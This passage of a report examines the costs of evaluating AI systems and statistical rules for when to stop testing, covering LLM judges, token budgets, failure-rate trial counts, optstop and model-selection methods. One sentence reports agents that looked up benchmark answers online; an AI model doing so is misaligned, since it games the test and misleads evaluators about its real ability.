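Including the evidence multiplied the odds of reaching a verdict by about 12.5 for the smaller judge and 12.6 for the larger one. By this measure, they were equally good at distinguishing the packet with the evidence from the one without it, but the larger judge required more before it would decide. With the evidence in the packet, the smaller judge gave 35 more right verdicts and 22 more wrong ones than the larger one. If declining to decide counts as zero, the smaller judge is better only when a wrong verdict loses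 less than about 1.6 times what a right one gains.

Pavlíček and colleagues developed their instructions on the smaller model and switched off the models' reasoning, and these choices may partly explain the larger model's reluctance.

They also tested a procedure that requires quoted evidence for a verdict. Two models propose quotations, a program checks that the quotations are in the packet, and a third model decides what each one shows. With the 9-billion-parameter model in every role, this procedure still reached a verdict on 38 claims without the relevant evidence, only slightly fewer than the single judge's 43. For example, the models refuted the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals by using a genuine but irrelevant quotation about a prank website called React 365.

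### Training a model when to close a case

Accident investigators often have to report that they could not determine a cause. To teach models when to do the same, Bi, Wang and Ma built a set of 731 cases from aviation, rail, shipping, chemical accidents, vehicle defects and server failures (*Not Until the Evidence Says So*, 2026). The model starts with a short brief, a few items of evidence and a list of neutral titles for the rest, typically more than a hundred items. In each turn, it writes down its current hypotheses and requests up to 12 items. Within 15 turns, it must either close the case with a cause or leave it open and say what is missing.

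The main test used 64 cases from official reports, which had determined a cause in 23 and left the other 41 undetermined. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a commercial model, named the right cause in 84% of cases but also closed 17 of the 41 undetermined ones. It inferred causes well but stopped too early or claimed too much.

Bi and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model in two stages. It first learned from 545 example investigations written by a stronger model that had seen the official findings. It then practised on its own, with a reward of +1 for each correct decision to close a case or leave it open, −1 for each incorrect one, and small penalties for faults such as taking too many turns.

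Closure accuracy can mislead because the source of a case reveals much of the answer. Most of the US aviation cases stayed undetermined, while most reports from the transport and chemical safety boards named a cause. When accuracy is calculated separately for these two kinds of case and then averaged, a rule that uses only the source scores 83.0% and the fully trained model scores 83.3%. When Bi and colleagues compared cases from the same source, the rule fell to 50% but the model still reached 74.1%, so the model had learned to use more than the source.

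They also removed evidence directly from 23 cases. One version lacked the items the conclusion depended on, and a control version lacked the same number of other items. A model that bases its decisions on the evidence should close far fewer cases in the first version.

| Model | Closed when the report gave a cause | Left open when it did not | Closed after losing other items | Closed after losing the key items |
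|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 9B model | 81% | 19% | 93% | 87% |
| After learning from examples | 45% | 93% | 52% | 26% |
| After practice with rewards | 81% | 85% | 77% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 59% | 100% | 93% |

Training on examples made the model much more cautious and more responsive to the key evidence, but its ability to find causes hardly changed, rising from 54% to 56%. The share of answers that presented a mere suggestion as established fell from 97% to 35% according to one LLM judge, and from 81% to 11% according to another. When the model left a case open, it named the specific missing evidence only 32% of the time.

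Training with rewards made the decisions more accurate but less dependent on the key evidence. Removing the key items reduced case closures by 26 points before this training and by 16 points after it. With only 23 cases, these differences are uncertain, and a model may sometimes have had good reason to close a case on the remaining evidence. Bi and colleagues also chose the final version of the model using a set that included 22 of the 64 test cases, which may have inflated its measured accuracy.

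Leaving a solvable case open reduced the reward as much as closing an unsolved one. An organisation would have to choose different values for these losses if a wrong finding would lead it to ground a fleet of aircraft, or a missing one would lead it to keep flying them.

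## What evaluating an AI system costs, and what each evaluator loses by a mistake

The running example assumes a cost for each test and a loss for each kind of mistake, but real evaluators have to work these numbers out. The cost of an observation has at least five parts: the computation the model uses, the grading, the writing of the tasks, the human attempts needed to interpret a score, and the delay.

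### What one trial costs

Computation is the easiest cost to measure. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 trials of nine models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), or $1.84 per trial. Costs varied widely between benchmarks. One pass through the cheapest cost $13 on average, and one through the most expensive cost over $450. They left out Claude Opus 4.1 on the most expensive benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

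Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, broke down the same leaderboard's costs by task. The median ranged from $0.18 for a competitive programming problem to $3.26 for a repair to real software. These repairs cost from $0.08 to $32, depending on the model and its set-up. On GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches and reasoning, the median was $0.85 per question. The most expensive pass through GAIA cost $2,829, or about $17 per question, before discounts for reusing text the model had already processed.

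Part of this spread comes from the scaffold, the program around a model that gives it tools and controls its retries. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, an article published on Hugging Face in 2026, reports that Exgentic's $22,000 comparison found a 33-fold difference in cost between agent set-ups on identical tasks. Spending more doesn't reliably produce a better score. Kapoor and colleagues paid $1,577 to run one combination of model and scaffold on a set of web tasks and $171 to run another, which scored two percentage points higher.

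Grading costs almost nothing when a short program can check the answer. It costs much more on PaperBench, where an agent has to reproduce 20 machine learning papers. The Hugging Face article puts the model's work at about $400 per paper and the grading at $66 with a cheap LLM judge. With a stronger judge, grading would cost about $830 per paper, roughly twice as much as the model's work.

Writing the tasks also costs money. *EnactToM* (2026), a test of whether agents can reason about what others know, used a language model to write its tasks. Each candidate task cost $0.74, but only about one in 13 passed the checks, so each accepted task cost $9.70. That would pay for about 38 trials with the most expensive model tested. Tasks written by experts probably cost far more. An evaluator can spread this cost over many models, but only while the answers stay secret. Kapoor and colleagues found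 eight cases in which agents had looked up a benchmark's answers online.

Having people attempt a test can cost more than running the model on it. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, built RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks with a limit of eight hours each, and collected 71 attempts by human experts. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord puts the cost of a human software engineer at about $120 an hour. At that rate, 71 full-length attempts would cost about $68,000, while the processors for one pass by an agent cost between $140 and $840. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, has only a few human attempts for the six longest tasks in its cybersecurity tests.

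Delay depends on how many trials the evaluator can run at once. Kapoor and colleagues used hundreds of virtual machines to cut evaluations from weeks to hours. Wald's test can't take full advantage of parallel trials because the evaluator looks at each result before starting the next trial. When set for 5% errors, it needs an average of 55 trials for a safe system, which take 18 days if each trial lasts eight hours. The equivalent batch of 89 trials, run in parallel, takes eight hours. An evaluator who loses a lot from each day of delay may do better with the batch.

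### Cheaper models, but not cheaper tests

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, collected model prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year, although the estimate for software tasks is very uncertain. Over the same period, the cost of running a benchmark stayed level or rose because evaluators kept testing newer models, which are often larger and write much more text before answering. For the best model available at each date, the cost rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, so evaluators who have to judge the newest systems can't count on falling prices.

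Running fewer tasks saves much more computation with simple question sets than with agent benchmarks. According to the Hugging Face article, researchers cut the computation for HELM, an early collection of question sets, by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. Ndzomga's method for agent benchmarks removes only 44% to 70% of the tasks, which reduces their number by a factor of about two to three. Agent benchmarks are already short, and their results depend on the scaffold as well as the model.

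Even this saving is not equally useful to every evaluator. Ndzomga's shortened benchmarks preserved the ranking of agents well, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 for the best selection methods. But the share of variation in full scores they could predict fell from 90% to 54% in the hardest comparison. This may be good enough for a leaderboard, but not for a regulator who needs to know how often a particular system fails.

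### How long the model may work

The evaluator must also make a second stopping decision within each trial, about how long the model may work on the task. The usual limit is a token budget, a cap on the number of tokens (word fragments) the model may process and write in one attempt.

A limit on tokens can change an evaluation's result considerably. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on software tasks. The improvement was about 22% on mathematics and academic questions, where the budget went up to 5 million in one test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail from the same research, comparing each benchmark's usual budget with a larger one for six models.

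| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (software) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

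The small gains on software don't contradict AISI's 25%, because the usual budgets there are already close to or above 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is rough, since it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. McFadyen and colleagues let the models submit many answers and counted a trial as solved if any was right. In half of the trials, they told the model whether each answer was correct. This is a reasonable way to estimate what an attacker could achieve, because an attacker can see whether a break-in has worked, but it is less suitable for a user who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

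If the budget runs out before the model solves the task, the evaluator doesn't know whether the model would have solved it with a larger budget. Statisticians call this a censored observation. It counts as a failure to solve the task within that budget, but it doesn't prove that the model can't solve the task at all.

Suppose an evaluator runs ten trials with 10 million tokens each and the model solves four. The evaluator picks three of the other six at random and lets them continue to 50 million tokens, and the model solves one more. Six of the ten trials were unsolved at 10 million tokens, and two of the three that continued were still unsolved at 50 million. The best estimate of the unsolved share at 50 million is 0.6 × 2/3 = 40%, so the estimated success rate is 60%. Counting the three trials stopped at 10 million tokens as failures would give 5/10, or 50%.

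Treating low-budget trials as full attempts is most serious when success would be a sign of danger. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Suppose a dangerous model has these success rates, a harmless model succeeds 1% of the time with either budget, and the evaluator starts from even odds. Ten failures at 2 million tokens multiply the odds that the model is dangerous by (0.95/0.99)¹⁰, or 0.66, which leaves a probability of 40%. An evaluator who treats those failures as if they had occurred at 50 million tokens would multiply the odds by (0.70/0.99)¹⁰, or 0.03, and conclude that the probability is only 3%.

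Short trials can still be efficient if the evaluator interprets them correctly. In this example, they give about twice as much information per token as long trials when the model is harmless, but they cannot detect abilities that appear only after a long attempt. Models solved about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the hardest tasks first.

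METR tries to avoid this problem by letting models work until their performance levels off, according to Ord. In a comparison of two coding agents, METR (2026) plotted each agent's score at different numbers of tokens, counting each trial as a failure until it finished. Claude Opus 4.5 showed no clear plateau with one of the scaffolds, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens instead of 8 million. Ord points out that METR sometimes runs a model far beyond the point where it levels off, so its total spending can be much higher than what the performance costs.

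A model whose performance levels off has also not necessarily reached its limit. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that longer attempts soon stopped helping ten leading models. But the study left out methods that compress earlier text to make room for more work, such as the one McFadyen and colleagues used, so the plateau may be partly due to the set-up. By contrast, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau even at 100 million tokens.

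A single trial is affordable even with a large token budget. AISI's trials with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, with a limit of 100 million tokens, one attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. The total becomes large when the evaluator needs many tasks and several trials of each.

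One way to choose a budget is to minimize the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high when the budget is too small for the model to succeed, and it rises again when most of the extra tokens go to hopeless attempts. AISI recommends looking for the budget between these extremes where the cost is lowest. That budget is sensible for someone who wants to use the model economically, but it is a poor limit for a safety evaluator, because an attacker with a valuable target may be willing to pay far more per success.

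### The price of a low failure rate

The number of trials depends mainly on how rare a failure must be. If a system fails with probability *p*, the probability of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, the evaluator sets this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

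For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. Thus 300 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 1%, and 3,000 support a rate below 0.1%. A Bayesian who starts with every failure rate equally likely gets almost the same limit, 3/(*n* + 1).

Reducing the tolerated failure rate tenfold therefore takes ten times as many trials. The table uses three of the prices above and includes only the cost of the model's computation.

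| Tolerated failure rate | Clean trials needed | At $0.85 per trial (GAIA median) | At $10 per trial (50 million tokens) | At $85 per trial (100 million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | $26 | $300 | $2,550 |
| 1% | 300 | $255 | $3,000 | $25,500 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | $2,550 | $30,000 | $255,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | $25,500 | $300,000 | $2,550,000 |

These numbers are minimums, because a single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*. An evaluator who planned for one failure would need about 474 trials to support a rate below 1%. A system that fails 0.5% of the time meets the 1% standard but has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. The evaluator also can't restart the count after each failure, because even a system that fails exactly 1% of the time will eventually produce 300 clean trials in a row, after about 1,940 trials on average.

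The trials also have to be independent, as in Wald's test. The Hugging Face article cites a customer service test in which an agent's success rate dropped from 60% on one trial to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. If the trials had been independent, the second figure would have been 0.6⁸, or less than 2%. The agent evidently tended to succeed repeatedly on some tasks and fail repeatedly on others.

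Showing that a model is 99% reliable takes many tasks, and good tasks are scarce. METR publishes the length of task that a model completes half the time, but not the equivalent length for 99% reliability. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks. Even if a model completed all 228, the result would support only the claim that its failure rate is below about 1.3%, which falls short of showing 99% reliability. To measure how reliability changes with task length, an evaluator would need a similar number of tasks at each length.

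### Who loses what

Evaluators differ in what they spend and in what they lose by a mistake. A false pass means accepting a bad system, and a false alarm means rejecting a safe one. Table entries that begin with a source's name come from that source, and the others are illustrative.

| Evaluator | Price per observation | Loss from a false pass | Loss from a false alarm | Deadline | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
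| Developer | Own computing costs, plus staff | Recall, lawsuits, lost reputation; outsiders bear part of the harm | Lost sales while the system waits | Planned release date | Full, including internal versions |
| Public institute | AISI: about $10 per cyber trial at 50 million tokens | A warning that comes too late | Less trust in its next warning | Developer's release date | McFadyen and colleagues: a model version supplied by the developer |
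| Regulator | Staff time, or an auditor's fee | Harm to the public | A useful product delayed | Set by law | Whatever the law lets it demand |
| Buyer | Ndzomga: medians of $0.18 to $3.26 per task | A failed project until the contract ends | A worse or more expensive product | Purchase date | Public interface |
| Leaderboard operator | Kapoor and colleagues: about $1.84 per trial | A bad system ranked too high | A good system ranked too low | None, but results go out of date | Kapoor and colleagues: public interfaces, with free credits from OpenAI for its models |
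| User | A few minutes of checking | Acting on a wrong answer | Doing the work by hand | Often minutes | Chat window |

AI developers can set conditions on evaluators' access to their systems. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. This arrangement can create a conflict of interest.

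Comparing a regulator with a buyer in the running example shows how much the losses matter. The regulator has the original losses of 100 for a false pass and 20 for a false alarm. The buyer can cancel the contract after a month and loses only 3 from either mistake. Both pay 0.05 per test, start from even odds and see the same results.

The buyer's best rule is simple enough to check by hand. After a failure, the buyer should reject the system, because recovering from it would take more passes than they are worth. Otherwise, the buyer should continue as long as the next test is worth its price. At a probability *p* that the system is bad, the next test reveals a failure in a bad system with probability 0.1*p*, which saves 3. It reveals one in a safe system with probability 0.02(1 − *p*), which loses 3. The buyer should therefore adopt the system once

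0.3*p* − 0.06(1 − *p*) < 0.05,

which means once *p* is below about 30.6%. That takes ten straight passes.

| | Buyer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Accept when the probability of "bad" is below | 30.6% | 1.1% |
| Reject when it is above | about 61% | 92.5% |
| Straight passes needed to accept | 10 | about 54 |
| Chance of accepting a bad system | 35% | 1.0% |
| Chance of rejecting a safe one | 18% | 4.9% |
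| Average tests if safe | 9 | 83 |
| Average tests if bad | 7 | 36 |
| Expected total loss | 1.2 | 3.9 |

After ten straight passes, the buyer and the regulator both think there is a 29.9% chance that the system is bad. The buyer adopts it, while the regulator keeps testing and would hold it back if it had to decide then. If the very first test is a failure, the buyer rejects the system and the regulator keeps testing.

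Neither the buyer nor the regulator would gain by using the other's rule. The buyer would spend about 3 on tests under the regulator's rule, twice the 1.5 that the buyer expects to lose by deciding without tests. The regulator's expected loss under the buyer's rule would be about 19.7, almost twice the loss from holding back every system untested.

If a test costs more than 0.12, the buyer should decide at once, whatever the prior. For the regulator, that threshold is 1.33. Because the two stop testing at such different points, a buyer who hears only that the regulator has not yet cleared a system learns little about whether to adopt it.

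## Stopping rules built for AI evaluations

The buyer and the regulator in the running example stop at different points because they lose different amounts from a mistake. Most stopping rules built for AI evaluations leave those losses out. They are based instead on how precise the evaluator wants the result to be or how many trials the evaluator can run.

### Estimating one score

In August 2026, AISI released optstop, an open-source tool that works with Inspect, the institute's software for running evaluations. Pilditch (2026) explains how it works in *Knowing When to Stop: Bayesian Optimal Stopping for LLM Evaluations*. The evaluator divides the evaluation into groupings, usually one model on one set of tasks, and plans a number of items and epochs for each. During the run, the tool decides which of the planned trials to skip.

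It does this at two levels. For each item, it estimates how often the model succeeds and calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability (97% by default). Once that interval is narrower than a chosen width, the tool skips the item's remaining epochs. For the grouping as a whole, it combines the items in a hierarchical model. If *p*ᵢ is the success probability on item *i*, the model for pass-or-fail scores assumes

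ln[*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ)] = μ + σ*z*ᵢ,

where μ is the typical level, σ is how much the items differ, and *z*ᵢ is a standard normal variable. The tool estimates μ and σ together with every *p*ᵢ, so results on other items help to estimate an item with only two trials. The grouping's score is the average of the *p*ᵢ. When the interval for that average is narrow enough, the tool ends the whole grouping. A target width of 0.05 means a margin of 2.5 percentage points either way.

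Some results vary too much to reach the target in a reasonable time, so optstop has a second rule, called stabilisation. It fits a straight line to the most recent interval widths and stops if the slope is close to zero. Interval widths always level off because they shrink roughly with the square root of the number of trials, but four times as many trials would still halve them. AISI's *Optimal stopping* therefore overstates the case when it says that the data at this point "has nothing more to tell us". If neither rule applies, the grouping runs to its full budget.

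Stopping early is riskiest when successes are rare, because a single success may be a sign of a dangerous ability. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so a target of 0.05 requires an actual width of 0.01.

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, combining three kinds of score (pass or fail, a rubric from 0 to 10, and a continuous scale) with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 items and ten epochs, or roughly 2,000 trials. The tool ran every trial and only recorded where it would have stopped, so Pilditch could compare the early score with the full one on the same data. Stopping early would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials, and 81% on average. On a scale from 0 to 1, the early scores differed from the full ones by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most. Continuous scores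 saved the most trials (95% on average) and pass-or-fail scores the least (73%), because a pass or a fail carries less information.

The extra caution for rare successes did not apply in this test, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time. Pilditch checked it separately on synthetic data with a success rate of 0.65%. Without the extra caution, the tool stopped after 120 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With it, the tool stopped after 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. But this check applied the caution to any estimate below 10%, and the default threshold is 1%. With the default, the tool might still have stopped after 120 trials, because its estimate of 2.7% was above the threshold. De Heide and Grünwald's warning about convenient priors also applies here, because the default prior is centred on 50% and probably pulled the early estimate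 upwards.

The intervals may also be narrower than an evaluator would want. In simulations, intervals that should have contained the true success rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to small samples and to the indirect way the model estimates the rate, and says that optstop is designed to produce a narrow interval, not to guarantee a particular coverage level.

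The gap arises because the interval describes the model's average on the items in the test, while the simulation compared it with the average over the whole population that supplied those items. In that simulation, the choice of items added as much variance as the randomness of the answers, so the intervals were too narrow by a factor of √2. A 94% interval that is too narrow by this factor contains the true value about 82% of the time. Running more epochs does not fix this, so an evaluator who wants to know how a system will perform on new tasks needs more items.

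Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, offer a frequentist alternative, which applies the planned looks of clinical trials to AI evaluations. The evaluator runs the items in batches and calculates an interval after each one. The intervals keep the stated confidence over all the planned looks together, so the evaluator may stop at any of them for any reason. Arviv and colleagues suggest six reasons:

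- One model is significantly better than another.
- Two models are so close that the difference has no practical importance.
- The interval for a score is narrow enough.
- A score is clearly above or below a threshold.
- A worthwhile improvement has become unlikely.
- Further batches would hardly narrow the interval.

The test used stored answers from 206 models that handle both images and text, on a benchmark of 14,400 examples. A margin of 2.5 points either way required about 20% of the examples, a margin of 2 points about 30%, and a margin of 1.5 points about half. The abstract calls 2.5 points the interval's width, but it is half the width, so the full width was five points, the same target as in the optstop test.

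Arviv and colleagues also compared 1,000 pairs of leading models. Their sequential method identified the better model in 76% of pairs, while a fixed sample of 1,200 examples did so in 55%. The comparison favors the sequential method, which could use all 14,400 examples when necessary. Pairs that differed by more than 2 points usually required less than 40% of the examples, but those that differed by less than 1.2 points typically required all of them. An evaluator willing to treat differences of up to 2 points as ties can also stop early on many of these close pairs.

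### Choosing which items to run

An evaluator can also save trials by choosing informative items. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, gives each item a difficulty *b* and a sharpness *a*, and each model an ability θ. The probability of a right answer is

*P* = 1/[1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))].

The information an item provides about θ is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), which is highest when the item's difficulty matches the model's ability. For an item with *a* = 2, the information is 1 when the two match, but only 0.18 when the model's ability is 1.5 units above the item's difficulty. An adaptive test re-estimates θ after each answer and picks the most informative remaining item. It can stop once the standard error of θ, roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information, is small enough.

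According to Pilditch, a method of this kind by Peiyu Li and colleagues (2025) reduces the number of items by up to 90%. But it needs the values of *a* and *b* for every item, which evaluators normally estimate from the answers of many earlier models. A new benchmark has no such answers, and a test of a dangerous ability may not have them either. A single ability score can also be misleading if the new model does well on items that earlier models usually got wrong and badly on items they usually got right.

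Active testing takes a different approach. The evaluator draws some items more often than others and corrects for this by weighting the results. Suppose there are *N* items, the evaluator draws item *i* with probability *q*ᵢ, and *p̂*ᵢ is the predicted chance that the model answers it correctly. The result *Z*ᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each draw gives the estimate

average of all the predictions + (*Z*ᵢ − *p̂*ᵢ)/(*Nq*ᵢ).

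This estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor, because the second term corrects their errors. If the predictions are accurate, the estimate varies least when *q*ᵢ is proportional to √[*p̂*ᵢ(1 − *p̂*ᵢ)], the standard deviation of the answer. Survey statisticians call this Neyman allocation. The allocation is only approximate here because the evaluator has to predict the standard deviations.

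For example, suppose a model answers 80 easy items correctly 99% of the time and 20 hard ones half the time. Neyman allocation assigns 56% of the draws to the hard items and needs 44% fewer draws than uniform sampling for the same precision. But if the model gets the easy items right only 90% of the time, the same plan needs 25% more draws than uniform sampling. The unexpected failures come from items the evaluator rarely draws, so each one has a large weight in the estimate.

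Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, combined active testing with confidence sequences, whose intervals remain valid however often the evaluator checks the results. They predicted a new model's answers from earlier models' records on the same questions. If the predictions are wrong, the intervals are still valid but shrink more slowly. Very uneven sampling can also slow them down, because when some items have very large weights, the bets used to construct the intervals must be small to avoid losing everything, and evidence builds up slowly.

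Hsu and Shekhar found no sampling rule that was best in all their experiments. Choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes beat the adaptive rules, and uniform sampling with the betting method was competitive in all five settings. Their data were synthetic, and they describe the paper as preliminary. Still, an evaluator without good predictions has little reason to prefer anything more complicated than uniform sampling.

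Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cer-Eval*, avoid the need for earlier models' results. Their method represents each question as a vector of numbers, called an embedding, that captures its meaning. After a few initial trials, it repeats these steps:

1. Divide the questions into groups in which the model seems to perform similarly, based on the results so far.
2. Calculate the average score and margin of error for each group.
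3. Run another question from the group where it would reduce the overall margin most.
4. Stop when the overall margin is small enough.

An evaluator needs to ask only a few questions from a group on which the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. On AlpacaEval, a test of written answers, the method saved more trials after separating the questions GPT-4o handled well from those it handled badly.

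Cer-Eval's headline figure is a saving of 20% to 40% of the test questions. On two large benchmarks, MMLU and MATH, it saved 30% to 40% when Wang and colleagues accepted a margin 1.5 times that of the full test, but only 5% to 10% at the full test's own margin. On AlpacaEval, it saved only 10% even at the wider margin. A random sample of fixed size would have saved more at the wider margin. The formula Wang and colleagues use for the full test makes the margin proportional to 1/√*n*, so 1/1.5², or 44%, of the questions would be enough, a saving of 56%. However, the evaluator has to choose the margin beforehand and cannot change it along the way.

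### Picking the best model

A buyer who only wants to know which model is best does not need a precise score for the bad ones. Successive rejection divides a fixed budget into rounds and drops the lowest-scoring model after each one. *Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs* (Lyu et al., 2026) adds paired comparisons to this method, in which every remaining model answers the same questions.

Pairing helps because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and another 75%. If they answer different questions, the difference between their results has a variance of 0.35 per question. If they answer the same questions, and the first alone is right on 7% and the second alone on 2%, the variance falls to 0.09, so the buyer needs about a quarter as many questions. Lyu and colleagues prove that the method works better the more similar the models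 are. Across 15 benchmarks, it had the lowest average error rate of the methods they compared, and they report that it can cut the cost of finding the best model by a factor of three.

SySRs determines when to stop testing each model, but the buyer still has to set the total budget. Arviv and colleagues object that methods of this type often use up their budget before the answer is reliable enough. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) addresses this with PULSE, which has a proven guarantee of success at finite sample sizes. PULSE predicts missing scores from patterns across models and questions, and its estimates stay unbiased even when the predictions are poor. In tests that included about 2,200 models, it needed up to 46% fewer model calls than the earlier method UCB-E to find the best model 95% of the time.

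Sometimes models' answers are much easier to collect than to grade. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) describes Select-LLM, which chooses the questions whose graded answers would best distinguish the leading models. It starts with questions on which the models disagree most. To find the best model, it needed 15% to 82% fewer graded questions than the strongest rival method, depending on the dataset.

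*Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) includes the price of each trial directly in its method, GittinsEval, which chooses among configurations (combinations of a model, a prompt and settings). The evaluator sets an exchange rate between money and score, so each batch of questions has a price in score points. A configuration's index is the guaranteed score that would make the evaluator indifferent between accepting it and paying for another batch. With one batch left, this is Weitzman's reservation value for the configuration's final score. If that score has a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.04, the index is 0.75 at a price of 0.002 and 0.71 at a price of 0.01. With more batches left, the index comes from a Bellman equation, which the method solves in advance. The evaluator always tests the configuration with the highest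 index and stops when that configuration has already answered every question.

In tests on four groups of benchmarks, the recommended configuration was often almost as good as the best one after 1% to 2% of the cost of testing every configuration in full. With a suitable exchange rate, the stopping rule usually ended the evaluation at 1% to 10% of that cost. Savings this large require many candidates, because the rule cannot end the evaluation until one configuration has completed the benchmark. With ten equally priced candidates, the evaluator must spend at least 10%.

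The policy is optimal, under a normal approximation, if the evaluator may adopt only a fully tested configuration. In practice, Xie and colleagues also allow partly tested ones, and recommend the configuration with the highest estimated score minus one standard deviation. Subtracting the standard deviation is a sensible guard against early scores that are high by luck, but the proof does not cover adopting partly tested configurations, just as Weitzman's rule can fail when a buyer may adopt an untried model. The policy also treats configurations as independent, so it does not use the similarities between them that help SySRs.

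### What the savings depend on

The reported savings depend heavily on the size of the fixed evaluation. Optstop's test had a planned length of ten epochs of 200 items each. If the evaluator had planned only one epoch, five of the nine settings would have run all 200 trials, because their stopping points came later than that. The other four would have stopped after 54, 100, 142 and 152 trials, so the average saving across all nine would have been about 20% instead of the reported 81%. Pilditch acknowledges that a smaller planned evaluation leaves less to save.

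A fixed sample of the right size would have done about as well. Pilditch drew random samples of the same sizes at which optstop stopped. On average, they gave scores within 0.017 of the full run for pass-or-fail tests and within 0.003 for continuous ones. The right size varied between 54 and 857 trials in these settings, and optstop's advantage is that the evaluator does not have to know it in advance.

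Most of these rules also assume the evaluator runs the items in random order and that items in the same group are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. If a benchmark runs from easy to hard, an evaluator who stops early will overestimate the model. Inspect can shuffle the items but does not by default. When Pilditch replayed the rubric tests in shuffled order, the savings were 96% to 97%, compared with 57% to 92% in the original order. Pilditch recommends using difficulty to split groups that mix easy and hard items.

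Long agent tests leave even less room for savings. Suppose an evaluator can run only three epochs of 20 tasks and the agent succeeds half the time. If the 60 trials are independent, a 97% interval is still about 28 percentage points wide at the end, so a rule with a five-point target never stops early. AISI replies that when each trial is long and expensive, avoiding just a few saves a lot. This is true, but the rule must be able to stop after a few trials. Wald's test can do this when the evidence is strong, as when a system in the running example fails two of its first five tests.

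### A precise score is not a verdict

The width of an interval doesn't show which side of a decision threshold the score is on. Suppose the evaluator in the running example starts with a flat prior on the failure rate and stops when the 97% interval is narrower than five points. If a system never fails, the evaluator stops after 81 tests, but would have released it after about 54 under the cost-based rule. For a bad system with a 10% failure rate, reaching this precision takes roughly 680 tests, compared with an average of 36 under the cost-based rule. Over both kinds of system, the evaluator would spend about 21 on tests, twice the expected loss from holding back every system untested.

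A looser target can make the evaluator stop too soon. If the target width is ten points, an evaluator who has seen 4 failures in 91 tests would stop. The system then has a 27% probability of being bad, so the evaluator has to hold it back. Eight more passes would reverse that decision, and the cost-based rule would continue testing.

Pilditch anticipates this objection, replying that width rules are meant for describing how well a model performs and that other rules are better for choosing between hypotheses. This is a fair defence of optstop, but it means that an evaluator deciding whether to release a system needs a different rule. Wang and colleagues treat deciding whether a score is above or below a threshold as a separate goal, and the precision this requires depends on how far the score is from the threshold. A score ten times closer to the threshold requires roughly 100 times as many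 trials.

Arviv and colleagues used 50% of the examples to measure every model to within 2 points. When they added a threshold, dropping any model that scored below 60, they used only 30%, because 86 of the 206 models dropped out early. The evaluator chooses a confidence level, such as 95%, but the method does not relate this level to the loss from a wrong verdict. GittinsEval weighs the resources a trial uses against its benefit, but it measures that benefit in benchmark points, so it does not distinguish between the loss from releasing a bad system and the loss from holding back a safe one.

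| Method | Aim | Guarantee | What it needs | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
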